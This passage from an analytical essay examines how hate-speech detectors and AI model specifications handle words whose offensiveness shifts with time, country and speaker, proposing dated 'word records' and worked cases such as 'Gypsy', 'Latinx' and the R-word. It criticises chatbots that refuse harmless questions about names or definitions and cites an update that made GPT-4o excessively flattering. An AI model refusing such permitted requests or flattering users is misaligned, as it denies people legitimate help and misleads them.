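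The 90 percent confidence intervals for all eight include zero. For HateCheck, a test built from short sentences that probe particular weaknesses, the interval for the yearly Reddit scores runs from −0.59 to 0.13. The relationship could therefore be clearly negative or absent.

But the correlations don't match the scores printed in the same paper. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between average score on the yearly posts and score on HateCheck is about 0.70. For the other three standard tests, it is between 0.66 and 0.75. For accuracy on the pairs with new words, the rank correlations are between 0.57 and 0.68. It is unclear how the published figures came about, but the scores support nearly the opposite conclusion: models that did well on the standard tests mostly did well on the time-based ones too.

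Much of that correlation, however, comes from very weak models that failed everything. The standard tests were worse at ordering the strong models. The top three models on HateCheck came only ninth, tenth and eleventh on the yearly posts. All three belong to a family trained on several rounds of examples that people had written to fool earlier versions, and this training may have helped them more with test sentences than with ordinary Reddit posts. HateCheck would have been little help to a developer trying to predict which of two good models would do better on the yearly posts.

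### Flagging harmless and reclaimed uses

In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested several language models on material that included swearing without hatred and hatred without swearing. The models did consistently worse on both, which suggests that they were treating profanity as a sign of hatred. Making such a model stricter or more lenient won't help much, because a stricter model flags more harmless swearing and a more lenient one misses more hateful posts without swearwords.

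Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the speaker uses an insulting word but means something else by it. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built software to recognise reclaimed uses of words for LGBTQ+ people. The data were 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022 in Italian, Spanish and English. Five native speakers judged each post, and the majority decided whether the use was reclaimed. The organisers tried to balance each group of five by gender and by whether its members identified as LGBTQ+.

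The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for reclaimed posts and one for the rest. Annotator agreement is on a scale like kappa's.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Organisers' own simple system | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Best team | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

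Software that called every English post "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48, so the winning 0.64 is a modest result. If the winner scored about 0.95 on the posts that were not reclaimed, it scored only about 0.33 on those that were. The winning team used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and gave it a database of reclaimed terms. Larger and newer models might do better, but the annotators' low agreement limits how much can be concluded from any score. One English post counted as reclaimed although its writer says they use a slur for trans people only when working on cars, apparently as short for "transmission". A model that labelled the post "not reclaimed" because it took this to be a different word would be marked wrong.

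The Italian score is probably inflated. In the test posts, a respelled version of an Italian slur for gay men appeared 61 times, always reclaimed, while "trans" appeared 456 times and was reclaimed in only five. Software could score well by learning which spelling goes with which answer. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in how they chose the posts. They searched first for terms about homosexuality and then for positive words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so software may have learned to look for those positive words.

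The competition also barely tests whether systems recognise quoted slurs, because it puts every post that isn't reclaimed into the same class. In a Spanish example, a man complains that people in a passing LGBT parade shouted that he was gay too, and he repeats the slur they used. His post is labelled "not reclaimed", like a post that attacks gay people. A system could label both correctly without distinguishing the complaint from the attack. A developer who wants to know whether a model will help a victim write such a complaint needs separate categories for insults, quotations, reclaimed uses and other senses.

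### Does it help to know who is speaking?

For Italian and Spanish, the organisers let teams use the short biographies on authors' profiles, which could help because outsiders often can't use a reclaimed word as insiders do. More than half of the systems entered both with and without biographies did worse with them, and the largest improvement was about 0.03. Some teams blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover", which add text but no information.

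Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate from posts and biographies how likely an author was to belong to the LGBTQ+ community, and used the estimate to judge the use of the slur. Their best score in Italian was 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the organisers' simple system with biographies. In Spanish, both scored 0.70.

Tedeschini and Fasulo warn that they don't endorse using the estimator to infer or expose anyone's identity. Platforms should take that warning seriously, because a company that ran such software on all its users would end up with a list of people who are probably gay, which would be dangerous in some countries. Meta's decision not to guess the race of the South African user looks sensible by comparison. On this evidence, a platform using the estimator would take on a serious privacy risk without getting better at recognising reclaimed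 words.

### Judging old texts by present-day reactions

Current hate-speech detectors also misclassify sentences from old books. *Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested them on sentences from 25,061 English books published between 1750 and 2000. Two sets of tools flagged "Black should never be worn at a wedding", which is advice about clothes. They also flagged a warning from the early 1900s not to "get gay", which then meant to be cheeky, and a nineteenth-century sentence about people carrying bundles of firewood, because the old word for such a bundle is now a slur for gay men.

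To measure how common this is, the team needed to know how a word sounded at the time. They couldn't survey readers from 1800, so they estimated it. For each fifty-year period, their software found the 20 words used in the most similar contexts to a given word and averaged present-day human ratings of them, from −1 for unpleasant to 1 for pleasant. The score for "homeless" fell from 0.11 in the late eighteenth century to −0.56 in the late twentieth. They scored each sentence using the verbs, adjectives and adverbs in its most negative clause.

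Of the sentences that one detector flagged as hateful, 59 percent had a positive score in the earliest periods and 50 percent in the latest. Hegde and colleagues take the difference as a sign that detectors perform worse on older text. The comparison is weak, though, because about half of all sentences in the collection have positive scores. The flagged sentences were therefore no more negative than sentences in general, so either the detector was flagging almost at random or the scores don't reliably measure hatefulness.

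The individual examples are convincing evidence that detectors misread old words, but the percentages don't show how often, at least partly because the scores are unreliable. A plainly racist sentence from the early 1900s, claiming that Black people have no loyalty as a race, scored −0.02, which is practically neutral. The score for "bewitchments" rose from −0.20 to the maximum of 1.00 in fifty years, surely by chance, because of the few contexts it appeared in.

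The same team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text from one fifty-year period after another and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. After the last period, its perplexity on the oldest books had risen by 13 percent for sentences whose words had kept their tone, and by 34 percent for sentences with words whose tone had changed. Updating a model by training it further on recent text may therefore damage its grasp of older senses, especially for words whose tone has changed. Techniques designed to prevent forgetting reduced the damage, but worked much better for the stable words.

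### A list of nineteen words

A good test needs words with a known history. Franzese and colleagues tried to collect such words with the help of language models, and the difficulties they had are evidence about the models. They merged nine existing lists of abusive words and filtered the combined list in stages.

| Stage | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merged lists | 21,263 |
| Singular headwords of four letters or more with a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
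| Both an offensive and a neutral sense, and enough uses in old and recent texts | 2,503 |
| A small model, shown only the definitions, finds both kinds of meaning | 522 |
| Two larger models both find a change over time | 23 |
| The researchers check definitions and examples | 19 |

In the fourth stage, the team hid the word to keep out present-day associations. They couldn't do this in the fifth stage because the model had to say how people once took each word. Instead, they asked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to judge the 522 words twice, once as a linguist from the early twentieth century and once as a modern specialist in online abuse. A word counted as changed if it was judged offensive in only one of the two roles.

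The answers were very unstable. Lists from two runs of the same model overlapped by about 20 percent on average. If overlap means the shared words as a proportion of all the words in either list, two lists of twelve words would have had just four in common. Lists from the two models overlapped by about 5 percent. The team ran each model ten times and pooled the answers, which gave 48 words for one model and 36 for the other, and kept the 23 that appeared in both pools. Two random selections of those sizes from 522 words would share about three, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But a chatbot's answer to a single question about whether a word used to be offensive is not very reliable.

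The prompt for the early linguist also contained some of the answers. It stated that "snowflake" and "retarded" were not offensive, and both are on the final list. "Snowflake" was also one of five words the team used to check that the filter kept obvious cases. The prompt gave "Eskimo" as a word that was already offensive in the early twentieth century. This looks like the present-day bias the team wanted to avoid, since many speakers even now mean no insult by the word.

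The final list contains some errors. It treats "swine" as a farm animal that later became an insult, although Shakespeare has Richmond call Richard III a "foul swine". The model seems to have judged the older usage less offensive than it was. The list defines "knacker", a buyer of worn-out horses, but the accompanying count of uses is for "knocker". "Thuggish" appears only eight times in more than a billion sentences from newspapers of 1770 to 1964, which is very little evidence of how people understood it.

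All 19 words became more insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources. The old texts are mainstream newspapers, which seldom printed slurs except in quotations, while most of the recent ones come from extremist forums. A slur that later became respectable would rarely appear in the newspapers and could fall short of the minimum count. The prompts probably contributed too. The modern specialist was instructed to leave out only words whose present use is strictly harmless, so a partly reclaimed word would count as offensive in both periods and not as changed. The list is therefore not evidence that words seldom become less insulting.

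Franzese and colleagues suggest using the list to check whether moderation software flags "curry" in a recipe or "snowflake" in a weather report. This would be useful, but they haven't yet run the check on any system. It would test for only two of the three mistakes, since a model could pass by interpreting every old word charitably and still treat a reclaimed one as offensive.

In *Prompting Across Time*, Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2026) found that language models did better on insults in Early Modern English, roughly the language of Shakespeare's time, than on a modern collection of hate speech. They attribute this to the historical collection's clearer distinction between abuse and other language. Open insults are also easier to recognize than harmless uses of a word that has since become a slur, so the result doesn't contradict the examples from old books.

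The prompted models' results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, for both old and modern texts. Decision rules and worked examples had the strongest effects, while fuller definitions and background information mattered less. Smaller models trained specifically for the task were still more accurate than the prompted models, though some prompts narrowed the gap.

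## What model specifications and refusal policies could borrow

A decision rule in a prompt is little use to a model without current facts about the word, so a developer has to supply both. Dictionary editors have long recorded such facts. A developer could do the same by keeping a word record, a dated entry that gives a word's sense, label, evidence and next review date.

Developers should keep the rule on offensive language separate from the records of individual words, because a rule against demeaning people can outlast several changes in the names that groups prefer. Dictionary editors already do this by defining "offensive" once, in the key to the labels, and revising the entries one at a time. OpenAI has a published rule but no word records. It describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and tries to leave out details that may change while the intended behaviour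 stays the same. By that standard, word records belong in a file separate from the Spec.

The table lists the dictionary practices worth borrowing, a failure that each addresses, and how far AI developers or platforms have got.

| Practice | In dictionaries | Failure it addresses | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule apart from the records | A key defines each label and entries apply it | A model follows a sound rule with outdated knowledge of words | Meta has a policy and separate lists; OpenAI publishes only the rule |
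| Label senses | Each numbered sense has its own label | Chatbots refuse questions about Kike Hernandez | Meta lists spellings and leaves other meanings to moderators |
| Separate intention from reaction | "Derogatory" and "offensive" | Nobody can say whether flagging a compliment that contains a slur is an error | Neither OpenAI nor Meta in its public rules |
| Add qualifiers and regions | "Sometimes", "now chiefly South-East Asian" | A list can only ban a word or allow it | Meta lists by market, without qualifiers |
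| Keep old labels on file | Dated editions | Software judges old books by present reactions | OpenAI keeps dated versions of its Spec, which names no words |
| Cite evidence | Citation files | Later editors had no note explaining the 1961 label on "redskin" | Meta collects at least 50 posts but doesn't publish them |
| Set review dates and triggers | Quarterly revisions, themed reviews, corpus alerts | "Tugeges" stayed listed after its use had widened | Meta reviews its lists about once a year |
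| Take complaints from the people named | Letters and contact forms | Editors who read mostly white authors missed the insult in "redskin" | OpenAI invites comments on its Spec; Meta's lists are secret |
| Always allow defining, quoting and translating | Dictionaries include slurs and label them | Chatbots refuse to explain where a word came from | OpenAI, with conditions |

Labelling a word's senses takes careful work. "Gammon" means ham and, in Britain, is also a political insult for a kind of voter. It is also the name of a language that some Irish Travellers speak, according to *The Importance of accurate ethnic monitoring and data inclusion* (2025), a briefing paper from the Traveller Movement, a British charity. A record for the insult needs to mention the other two senses, or a model that reads it may respond cautiously to all three.

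Intention and reaction need separate fields because a model uses them for different tasks. When it chooses its own words, no insult is intended, so the likely reaction is what matters. When it judges somebody's post for harassment, the writer's intention matters much more. A single "offensive" field would force the developer to use the same answer for both.

The last practice in the table has the fewest drawbacks. Oxford Languages argues that people should be able to look up an offensive word because otherwise "they may not even realize it's offensive". Pettini cites the lexicographer A. E. Cloete, who similarly argues that editors who leave racist words out of dictionaries lose the chance to warn anybody about them. A chatbot that refuses to define a slur for someone learning English also misses the chance to warn them, and they may go on to say the word.

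OpenAI's 2025 text allowed hateful material for educational purposes if the model gave it proper context. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. An answer that quotes an antisemitic leaflet is acceptable if it explains how the line dehumanises people, but it breaks the rule if it gives only the quotation's decade and a remark that the slogan was common. For a single word, a definition and a label should be enough context, as they are for dictionary readers. The permission should cover only the word. Someone who asks for definitions in order to pick a taunt for a schoolmate is asking for help with the taunting, which OpenAI's rule already forbids.

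### A word record for "Gypsy"

"Gypsy" is a hard case because its acceptability depends on the country and the speaker, and because the usual replacement offends some of the people it refers to.

American dictionaries have become stricter about the word *Gypsy*. In 2019, Merriam-Webster labelled it "sometimes offensive" and the OED had no such label for it, according to the language blog Grammarphobia (2019). By June 2026, Merriam-Webster's *Gypsy* entry labelled the word "usually offensive" for the people and their language, and "often offensive" for a wanderer and for the verb meaning to roam. The editors accept that some people use the word neutrally or positively of themselves, and recommend "Roma" or "Romani" to everyone else. The American Heritage Dictionary's *Gypsy* entry labels the Romani sense "Often Offensive", but not the sense for travelling groups unrelated to the Romani. In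 its *gypsy* entry, Dictionary.com warns that people have also used the word as a disparaging slur, and recommends "Roma" for the people as a whole.

British sources treat the word differently. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* labels *Gypsy* only "sometimes offensive". *Tackling inequalities faced by Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities* (2019), a report by British MPs on the Women and Equalities Committee, explains that the committee asked many people from these communities how they preferred to describe themselves. Some found "Gypsy" offensive, but many were proud of it, so the report uses it. According to the Traveller Movement, a charity, Romani people in Britain still commonly call themselves Gypsies, while many European Roma reject the word because of its contemptuous overtones in Eastern Europe. The charity adds that British Romani people, and Irish and Scottish Travellers,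 find it offensive and inaccurate when others call them "Roma". A model that had learned only the American advice could therefore "correct" an English Gypsy by using a name that the person finds insulting.

The press quotations in Dictionary.com's entry for "Gypsy" show how mixed current use is. In 2026 the BBC reported a council's shortage of "Gypsy and traveller sites" in Basildon, used the boxer Tyson Fury's nickname, the Gypsy King, and reported on a comedian's joke about gypsies in the Holocaust. Counting these uses together would provide very little information about how offensive the word is.

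None of the evidence comes from a survey. The MPs relied on witnesses and community groups and gave no numbers, the Traveller Movement is a campaigning charity, and the American labels are editors' judgements. Grammarphobia also published a message from a Romani reader who said that "no true Roma" cared about the word, but this is one person's opinion and deserves little weight. A good record would show these limits. One written in December 2026 might look like this.

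| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Word and sense | "Gypsy", also "Gipsy": a member of the Romani people |
| Speaker's intention | Often neutral; sometimes derogatory |
| Reaction, United States | Usually offensive |
| Reaction, Britain | Sometimes offensive; many Romani people use the name with pride |
| Reaction, continental Europe | Offensive to many Roma |
| Reaction, elsewhere | Not yet assessed |
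| Self-description | Acceptable everywhere; follow the person's own choice |
| Alternatives | United States and continental Europe: "Roma" or "Romani", or the name of the person's own subgroup. Britain: "Romani" or "Romani (Gypsy)", but not "Roma" for British Romani people or for Irish and Scottish Travellers |
| Other senses, each with its own record | The language: "Romani" is the alternative. A wanderer, or to wander: often offensive. "Gyp", to cheat: offensive to many. Names of people, businesses and songs: keep |
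| Earlier labels | Merriam-Webster: "sometimes offensive" in 2019, "usually offensive" by June 2026. OED: none in 2019 |
| Evidence | Dictionary labels (four publishers); Women and Equalities Committee, witnesses, 2019; Traveller Movement, charity's account, 2025; BBC, council usage, August 2026 |
| Gaps | No survey of Romani people in any country; American reactions inferred from dictionaries |
| Last review | December 2026 |
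| Next review | December 2027, or sooner if a dictionary changes its label, a Romani organisation objects, or the British government changes its style |

The developer's rule, not the record, determines whether to use or avoid the word. Four ordinary requests show how the record and the rule work together.

### Four requests

When a user asks what "Gypsy" means, the model should answer directly. It could explain that "Gypsy" is a name for the Romani people, that it comes from "Egyptian" because people once wrongly believed they came from Egypt, that Americans usually treat it as offensive, and that many Romani people in Britain call themselves Gypsies. Even if it labels the word correctly, the model should also keep stereotypes out of the definition. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines Gypsies as people who traditionally travel around and live in caravans, and its example sentence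 is about an old woman telling fortunes. The Traveller Movement estimates that only 2 percent of Romani and Irish Traveller people in Britain live permanently on the move or at the roadside.

Suppose a model is helping a translator put a French novel from 1955 into English, and the narrator uses the ordinary French word of the time for Roma. "Gypsy" is the right translation because a translator's job is to reproduce the author's voice. "Roma" would give the narrator a later convention and hide something about the period. The absence of a warning in older dictionaries is a poor reason for the choice, since their editors had seldom asked Romani readers. If a character uses a contemptuous word, the English should be equally contemptuous. The model can mention the issue once, in case the translator wants to add a note at the front, and then continue helping.

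OpenAI's exception for transforming text that the user supplies would cover the abusive passages, within limits. Under the 2025 version, a title or a link is not enough, and the model must not fill in missing parts, but it should assume that the user has the right to provide the text. The exception applies to "limited requests", and OpenAI does not explain whether a whole novel counts as limited. The model shouldn't need the exception for the word "Gypsy" itself, because a narrator's neutral use isn't hateful content.

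When writing a web page for a British council, the model should use "Gypsy" and write the groups' names out. The UK government's *Writing about ethnicity*, last updated in October 2024, distinguishes Gypsy, Roma and Irish Traveller groups, avoids slashes between the names because they imply that the names mean the same, and prefers "groups" to "communities". "Traveller" takes a capital letter because it does in the government's standard list of ethnic groups, as a minister explained in an October 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Travellers* (2025). The model should avoid the acronym "GRT", which it has probably learned from years of official documents, because the Traveller Movement considers it outdated and says it leads officials to confuse the groups.

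The right wording also depends on the page's subject. A page about school places should include Roma, but a page about caravan sites would mislead readers if it listed them, because most Roma in Britain are not nomadic. For a county government in Ohio, the same request should produce "Roma" or "Romani". If the model can't tell which country the page is for, it should ask.

**Helping a user who calls herself a Gypsy.** If a woman tells the model that she is a Gypsy and asks for help with a talk at her daughter's school, the model should use her word throughout, without a warning or a request for proof. Someone could lie about this but would gain very little, because the permission covers the name and not abuse. If she later asks for a letter to a Roma family from Romania, the model should write "Roma" in the letter.

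OpenAI's October 2026 guidance on context supports this treatment. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or giving away private information. Privacy matters here because the Traveller Movement found that 76 percent of Romani, Roma and Traveller people had hidden their ethnicity to avoid discrimination. If the woman asks for help with a job application a month later, the model should not mention that she is a Gypsy unless she does.

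### Getting records to the model

A record of this kind runs to about 250 words. A thousand of them in the system prompt would add 250,000 words to every conversation, so the model should receive only the ones it needs. Software could do this in four steps:

1. It searches the user's message for spellings that have records, including variants such as "Gipsy".
2. It adds the matching records to the text that the model reads.
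3. The model works out the sense, the country and the speaker, and drafts an answer under the developer's rule.
4. The software searches the draft for spellings that have records, and the model revises the draft if it finds new ones.

The last step matters because the model may introduce a sensitive term the user never typed, for example when asked for a page about caravan sites. Alternative terms should also bring up the record, since "Roma" is the likelier mistake in Britain. This search matches spellings, like the filter that blocked Kike Hernandez, but a false match only adds some reading time.

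The developer could use the same records when it retrains a classifier, edits a blocklist or writes examples for the next model. Every part of the system would then work from one dated source, so a forgotten filter would be less likely to keep enforcing an outdated norm. OpenAI would also have to give the records enough authority to affect how the model interprets a root rule. A sentence in the Model Spec telling the model to consult the current record would probably be enough.

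Disputed words would also make good training examples. OpenAI says it wants a small number of examples near difficult boundaries, but Mowshowitz complains that many of those added in October 2026 have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The pair of web pages for Essex and Ohio, which call for different wording, would teach more about social norms than another refusal to write an insult.

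### Testing an update with paired prompts

An update can cause failures its developers did not intend. *SpecEval* cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was partly meant to make better use of user feedback but made the model excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited. The evaluation suite in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) is better suited to finding broad failures like this than to finding a change in one word.

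A test of a new record should therefore compare the system's answers before and after the update, using pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. For example, a developer might run this test after changing the American label for "Gypsy" from "sometimes offensive" to "usually offensive".

| Paired requests | Detail that differs | Correct result after the update |
|---|---|---|
| A school notice for a county in Ohio, and for a council in Essex | Country | The Ohio notice now has "Roma" or "Romani"; the Essex notice is unchanged |
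| An American's introduction to their own talk, and to a stranger's | Speaker | The first keeps the "Gypsy" that the user wrote; the second has "Romani" |
| A leaflet on the gypsy moth, and a quotation about it from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* | Own words or quotation | Both unchanged: the leaflet already had "spongy moth", the name American entomologists adopted in 2022, and the quotation keeps the old name |
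| A definition of "Gypsy", and of "Welsh" | Word | The first has the new label; the second is unchanged |

Most of the prompts should be ones whose answers should stay the same, because that is where unexpected damage appears. "Welsh" is the kind of control that Di Bonaventura and colleagues' test of new words lacked. If the model starts adding warnings to it, the update has made the model more cautious about names for peoples in general. The developer should also run every prompt several times on the old version to measure how much the answers vary without an update.

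The same prompts are used before and after the update, so the informative ones are those whose result changed. Suppose 100 answers should stay the same, and the model gets 96 right before the update and 90 after, with 8 going from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, ten changes would split at least that unevenly about 11 percent of the time (2 × (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024), so the evidence of damage is weak. With 200 prompts and the same proportions, the split would be 16 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Small test sets will therefore miss moderate damage, and a developer who updates many records at once should pool the control prompts for those records.

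A second model can score whether the answers follow the record, but not whether the record is right. To check that, the developer would have to show some of the answers to Romani readers in more than one country.

### Objections

A dictionary label such as "usually offensive" for "Gypsy" describes how people use and receive the word, but it doesn't determine whether a character in a novel, or a model, may say it. A developer who turned labels straight into bans would make the mistake that a minority of the Oversight Board warned against in the Polish case. The rule itself must state when a labelled word is allowed, so that people can read and dispute it. A workable rule might tell the model to use, in its own voice, the name that the people concerned prefer in that country, to keep the original word when it quotes or translates, and to use the terms that users apply to themselves. For the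 most severe slurs, the rule could be stricter and bar the model from using the word in its own voice, whoever asks.

That reply leaves one difficulty, because a dictionary also influences usage but does not write large amounts of text as a model does. If a model always writes "Roma" in American documents, "Roma" will become more frequent in the collections that editors search, and the model's own choice will look like evidence of general usage. The developer can reduce this effect by giving more weight to surveys and complaints than to counts, and by having the model follow preferences that people have already expressed rather than try to anticipate new ones. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

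Plenty of evidence shows that word lists miss context, including Meta's removal of posts that used reclaimed words. Records have less of this problem, because a match leads the model to read about the word's senses, regions and speakers, and doesn't block anything. But records can't help with abuse that uses only ordinary words or emojis. They may also do some harm if a model learns to treat any word with a record as dangerous, which is another reason for the control prompts.

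A more serious challenge is that a capable model may not need records. The strongest models of late 2026 can search the web, read several dictionaries and the Traveller Movement's paper, and reach the right wording for Essex unaided. OpenAI is moving in this direction. It said in October 2026 that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. In August it had removed guidance written for older models that did not reason before answering, according to its release notes, and the October version dropped most of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America reports. Proposing a thousand new entries goes against that trend.

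Even an intelligent model lacks facts from after its training cutoff, though, and it will search for them only if it has some sign that usage has changed. OpenAI's case for written rules also applies to records, since changes to a published text have to be explicit. Without a record, two councils could get different wording on the same day and neither could find out why. Still, the objection should keep the project small, because a model with a search tool will do well enough on most words. Records are worth writing only for words whose standing has recently changed or differs between countries or speakers, and for words that tests show the model gets wrong. That is probably hundreds of English words, not tens of thousands.

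The remaining worry is that a developer maintaining its own records would be deciding what counts as an insult for a very large number of users. Readers can compare dictionaries that disagree, but a chatbot's user sees one answer. Developers already have this power through training data, raters and filters, and records would make it more visible only if they were published. Publishing them would reveal little, since dictionary labels are already public. OpenAI has made the text of its Model Spec open source, partly to get public criticism.

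Sharing the power would require letting other people write some of the records. The UK government's style guide is a modest example. Its writers stopped using "BAME", an acronym for Black, Asian and minority ethnic people, and cite research in which people from ethnic minorities were three times more likely to agree than disagree that the term was unhelpful. They also ask readers for feedback. A developer could ask the groups named in its records for feedback too, and could license labels from dictionary publishers instead of writing its own. Oxford Languages already sells labelled data that customers use to filter content. But Pettini points out that Google, Microsoft and Apple all display Oxford's definitions, so relying on Oxford alone would extend an already concentrated authority. Taking labels from several publishers and recording their disagreements, as in the entry for "Gypsy", would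 avoid that, but the records would be longer and the model would have more decisions to make.

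## The risks of updating too quickly

With word records, a developer could change a model's norm about a word in a day, but could also make a mistake that quickly. Editors of printed dictionaries had years between editions, which gave time for a fashion to pass or a false report to be discovered. Online dictionaries have given up most of that time, and model developers should probably expect problems like the ones those dictionaries have had recently.

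### A name that may not settle

"Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino", "Latina" and "Hispanic". By the end of the 2010s, American academics, celebrities and news organisations were using it, and supporters argued that it included people the masculine and feminine forms leave out. A developer revising a style rule in 2019 could have cited all of this as evidence that respectful usage was moving to "Latinx".

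Most of the people "Latinx" describes disagreed with its use. Pew Research Center's *About One-in-Four U.S. Hispanics Have Heard of Latinx* reports the first survey results, from 2019. Noé-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez (2024), in *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019*, compare them with a November 2023 survey of 5,078 Hispanic adults.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of "Latinx" | 23% | 47% |
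| Had used it to describe themselves | 3% | 4% |
| Said it should not describe the Hispanic population (only those who had heard of it) | 65% | 75% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives the share of all Hispanic adults who rejected the word, which rose from about 15 percent to about 35 percent. The share who used it barely changed. Counting mentions would have shown only that the word was spreading.

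Labeling "Latinx" offensive would also have been premature, because people can reject a word without being insulted by it. Of those who had heard of the word, 36 percent thought its wider use was a bad thing, 12 percent a good thing, and 38 percent neither. A model that adopted "Latinx" as its default in 2019 and then refused to write it in 2024 would have been wrong both times. The better default is "Hispanic" or "Latino", which 81 percent prefer, with "Latinx" for people who choose it. Noé-Bustamante and colleagues estimate that 1.9 million adults have used it to describe themselves, including 13 percent of lesbian, gay and bisexual Latinos.

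Even that default may not last. "Hispanic" was less familiar until the federal government adopted it and used it in surveys such as the 1980 census. Many of the people it describes remain ambivalent about it. Another gender-neutral form, "Latine", has appeared, though only 18 percent of Hispanic adults in the US had heard of it in 2023.

### A norm planted by a hoax

In February 2017 an anonymous user of 4chan, a discussion board known for hoaxes, proposed flooding social media with the claim that the "OK" hand sign meant "white power". According to *How the “OK” Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017), by the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors hate groups, participants set up fake accounts and bombarded journalists and civil rights organisations with messages. They hoped that people on the left would condemn a harmless gesture and look foolish. The first attempt faded within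 days, but a second in late April spread widely.

Other people then made the claim partly true. Far-right figures and some white supremacists posed with the sign to provoke reactions, and by 2019 a few of them meant it sincerely. The man accused of killing 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, made the sign in court that March. ADL added it to its database of hate symbols in September, and one of its officials said that the hoax had been "essentially successful" (MPR News' *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* (2019)). The hoax may not fully explain the change, because the SPLC, an American civil rights group that tracks extremists, traces far-right use of the sign to 2015.

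ADL's delay of two and a half years looks right. Listing the sign in spring 2017 would have done what the hoaxers wanted. In its 2018 update, ADL still said that the sign was not quite a common white supremacist gesture, and quoted its researcher Mark Pitcavage as saying that such symbols usually take months or years to gain acceptance. By then, people had also written to ADL claiming that white supremacists had adopted the rainbow flag. A developer who invites complaints about words should expect similar messages.

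ADL's current entry, *Okay Hand Gesture*, is closer to a record of how the gesture is used than to a ban on it. It says that most uses are still harmless, that the sign proves nothing without other evidence, and that many people have been falsely accused of racism for using it. Software that flagged every picture of the gesture would automatically produce more false accusations.

Automatic discovery of new slurs is especially vulnerable to this kind of campaign. Suppose 100,000 of the 62 million tweets that Gao and colleagues searched contain a known slur, and a harmless word appears in 1,000 others. Hoaxers would need only about 190 tweets pairing the word with a slur for it to pass the system's hundredfold test and be listed as a slur. A developer can make this harder by counting independent sources instead of posts, and by checking when and where a claim first appeared.

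### More frequent abuse is not acceptance

"Mental retardation" entered clinical use in 1895 as a neutral replacement for terms such as "imbecile" and "moron", according to CNN's *The 'R-Word' is Back. How a Slur Became Renormalized*. Disability groups began a campaign against the insult "retarded" in 2009. Federal law dropped the clinical term in 2010, and the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses followed in 2013. The norm must have looked settled by the time students told the campaign's organisers that people rarely used the word any more and asked to focus on other kinds of inclusion (Mashable).

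In January 2025 Elon Musk used the word "retard" against a critic on X, the platform he owns. Benton and Peterka-Benton (2025), in *Use of the slur “retard” triples on X*, counted 312,642 posts containing it and found a rise of 207.5 percent. In November President Trump used the word in a post about the governor of Minnesota. Benton and Peterka-Benton (2025), in *“R-word” slurs triple on X after Donald Trump’s Thanksgiving post*, counted 1,129,438 posts over the following week and found a rise of 225.7 percent from the day before Trump's post to the day after.

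The second total is more than three times the first, but CNN reports that the January count covered two days. If so, the daily averages were almost the same, at about 156,000 and 161,000. The Western Front's *Using the R-word is so 2008*, a student opinion piece, reports a rise from 2,000 posts a day in 2020 to 46,000 in 2026. It credits the university where Benton and Peterka-Benton work but doesn't name a study, so the figures need confirming.

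None of these counts separates people who used the word from people who objected to it. Benton and Peterka-Benton accept that some posts may have criticised the president. They checked the most shared and most liked posts and found mostly approval of the word, which is good evidence about the most prominent accounts but weak evidence about the other million posts. An increase may also partly reflect weaker moderation, since X's efforts against the word receded under Musk and Meta relaxed its enforcement in 2025.

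People with intellectual disabilities still object to the R-word. Sophie Stern, an actress with Down syndrome, told CNN that it "still hurts my feelings", even when people aren't talking about her. Madeline Stuart, a model who also has Down syndrome, said that jokes using it "are making us feel like we are the joke" (NOTUS's *Why the R-Word Is the Defining Slur of the Trump Era*). Sarah Palin, the former Republican governor of Alaska, whose son has Down syndrome, has objected too, criticising conservatives who think it "hip" to use the word.

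The podcaster Joe Rogan called the return of the word "retarded" "one of the great culture victories". When a reporter told Trump that many people consider it a slur, he repeated the insult and asked, "You have a problem with it?" Neither argued that the word had become harmless, and calling its return a victory makes sense only if others still object to it. The defenders' best argument is that many speakers have no disabled person in mind, and that "moron" and "idiot" once had clinical uses too. A neurodiversity advocate writing for NOTUS accepts that children who used the word often weren't consciously mocking disabled people. The word could eventually lose its clinical association, as "moron" did. But doctors were still using the clinical term in 2013, so many living people have had it as a diagnosis.

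A developer should therefore treat the increase as evidence about speakers and keep the "offensive" label. If the word were becoming accepted, the people it names would object less, and speakers would stop using it to provoke. Conservatives are also still arguing over whether to use the word. In November 2026 a political consultant advised them to give it up, and Brett T. (2026), in *That Backfired*, described the advice as a failure.

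### A label released during a hearing

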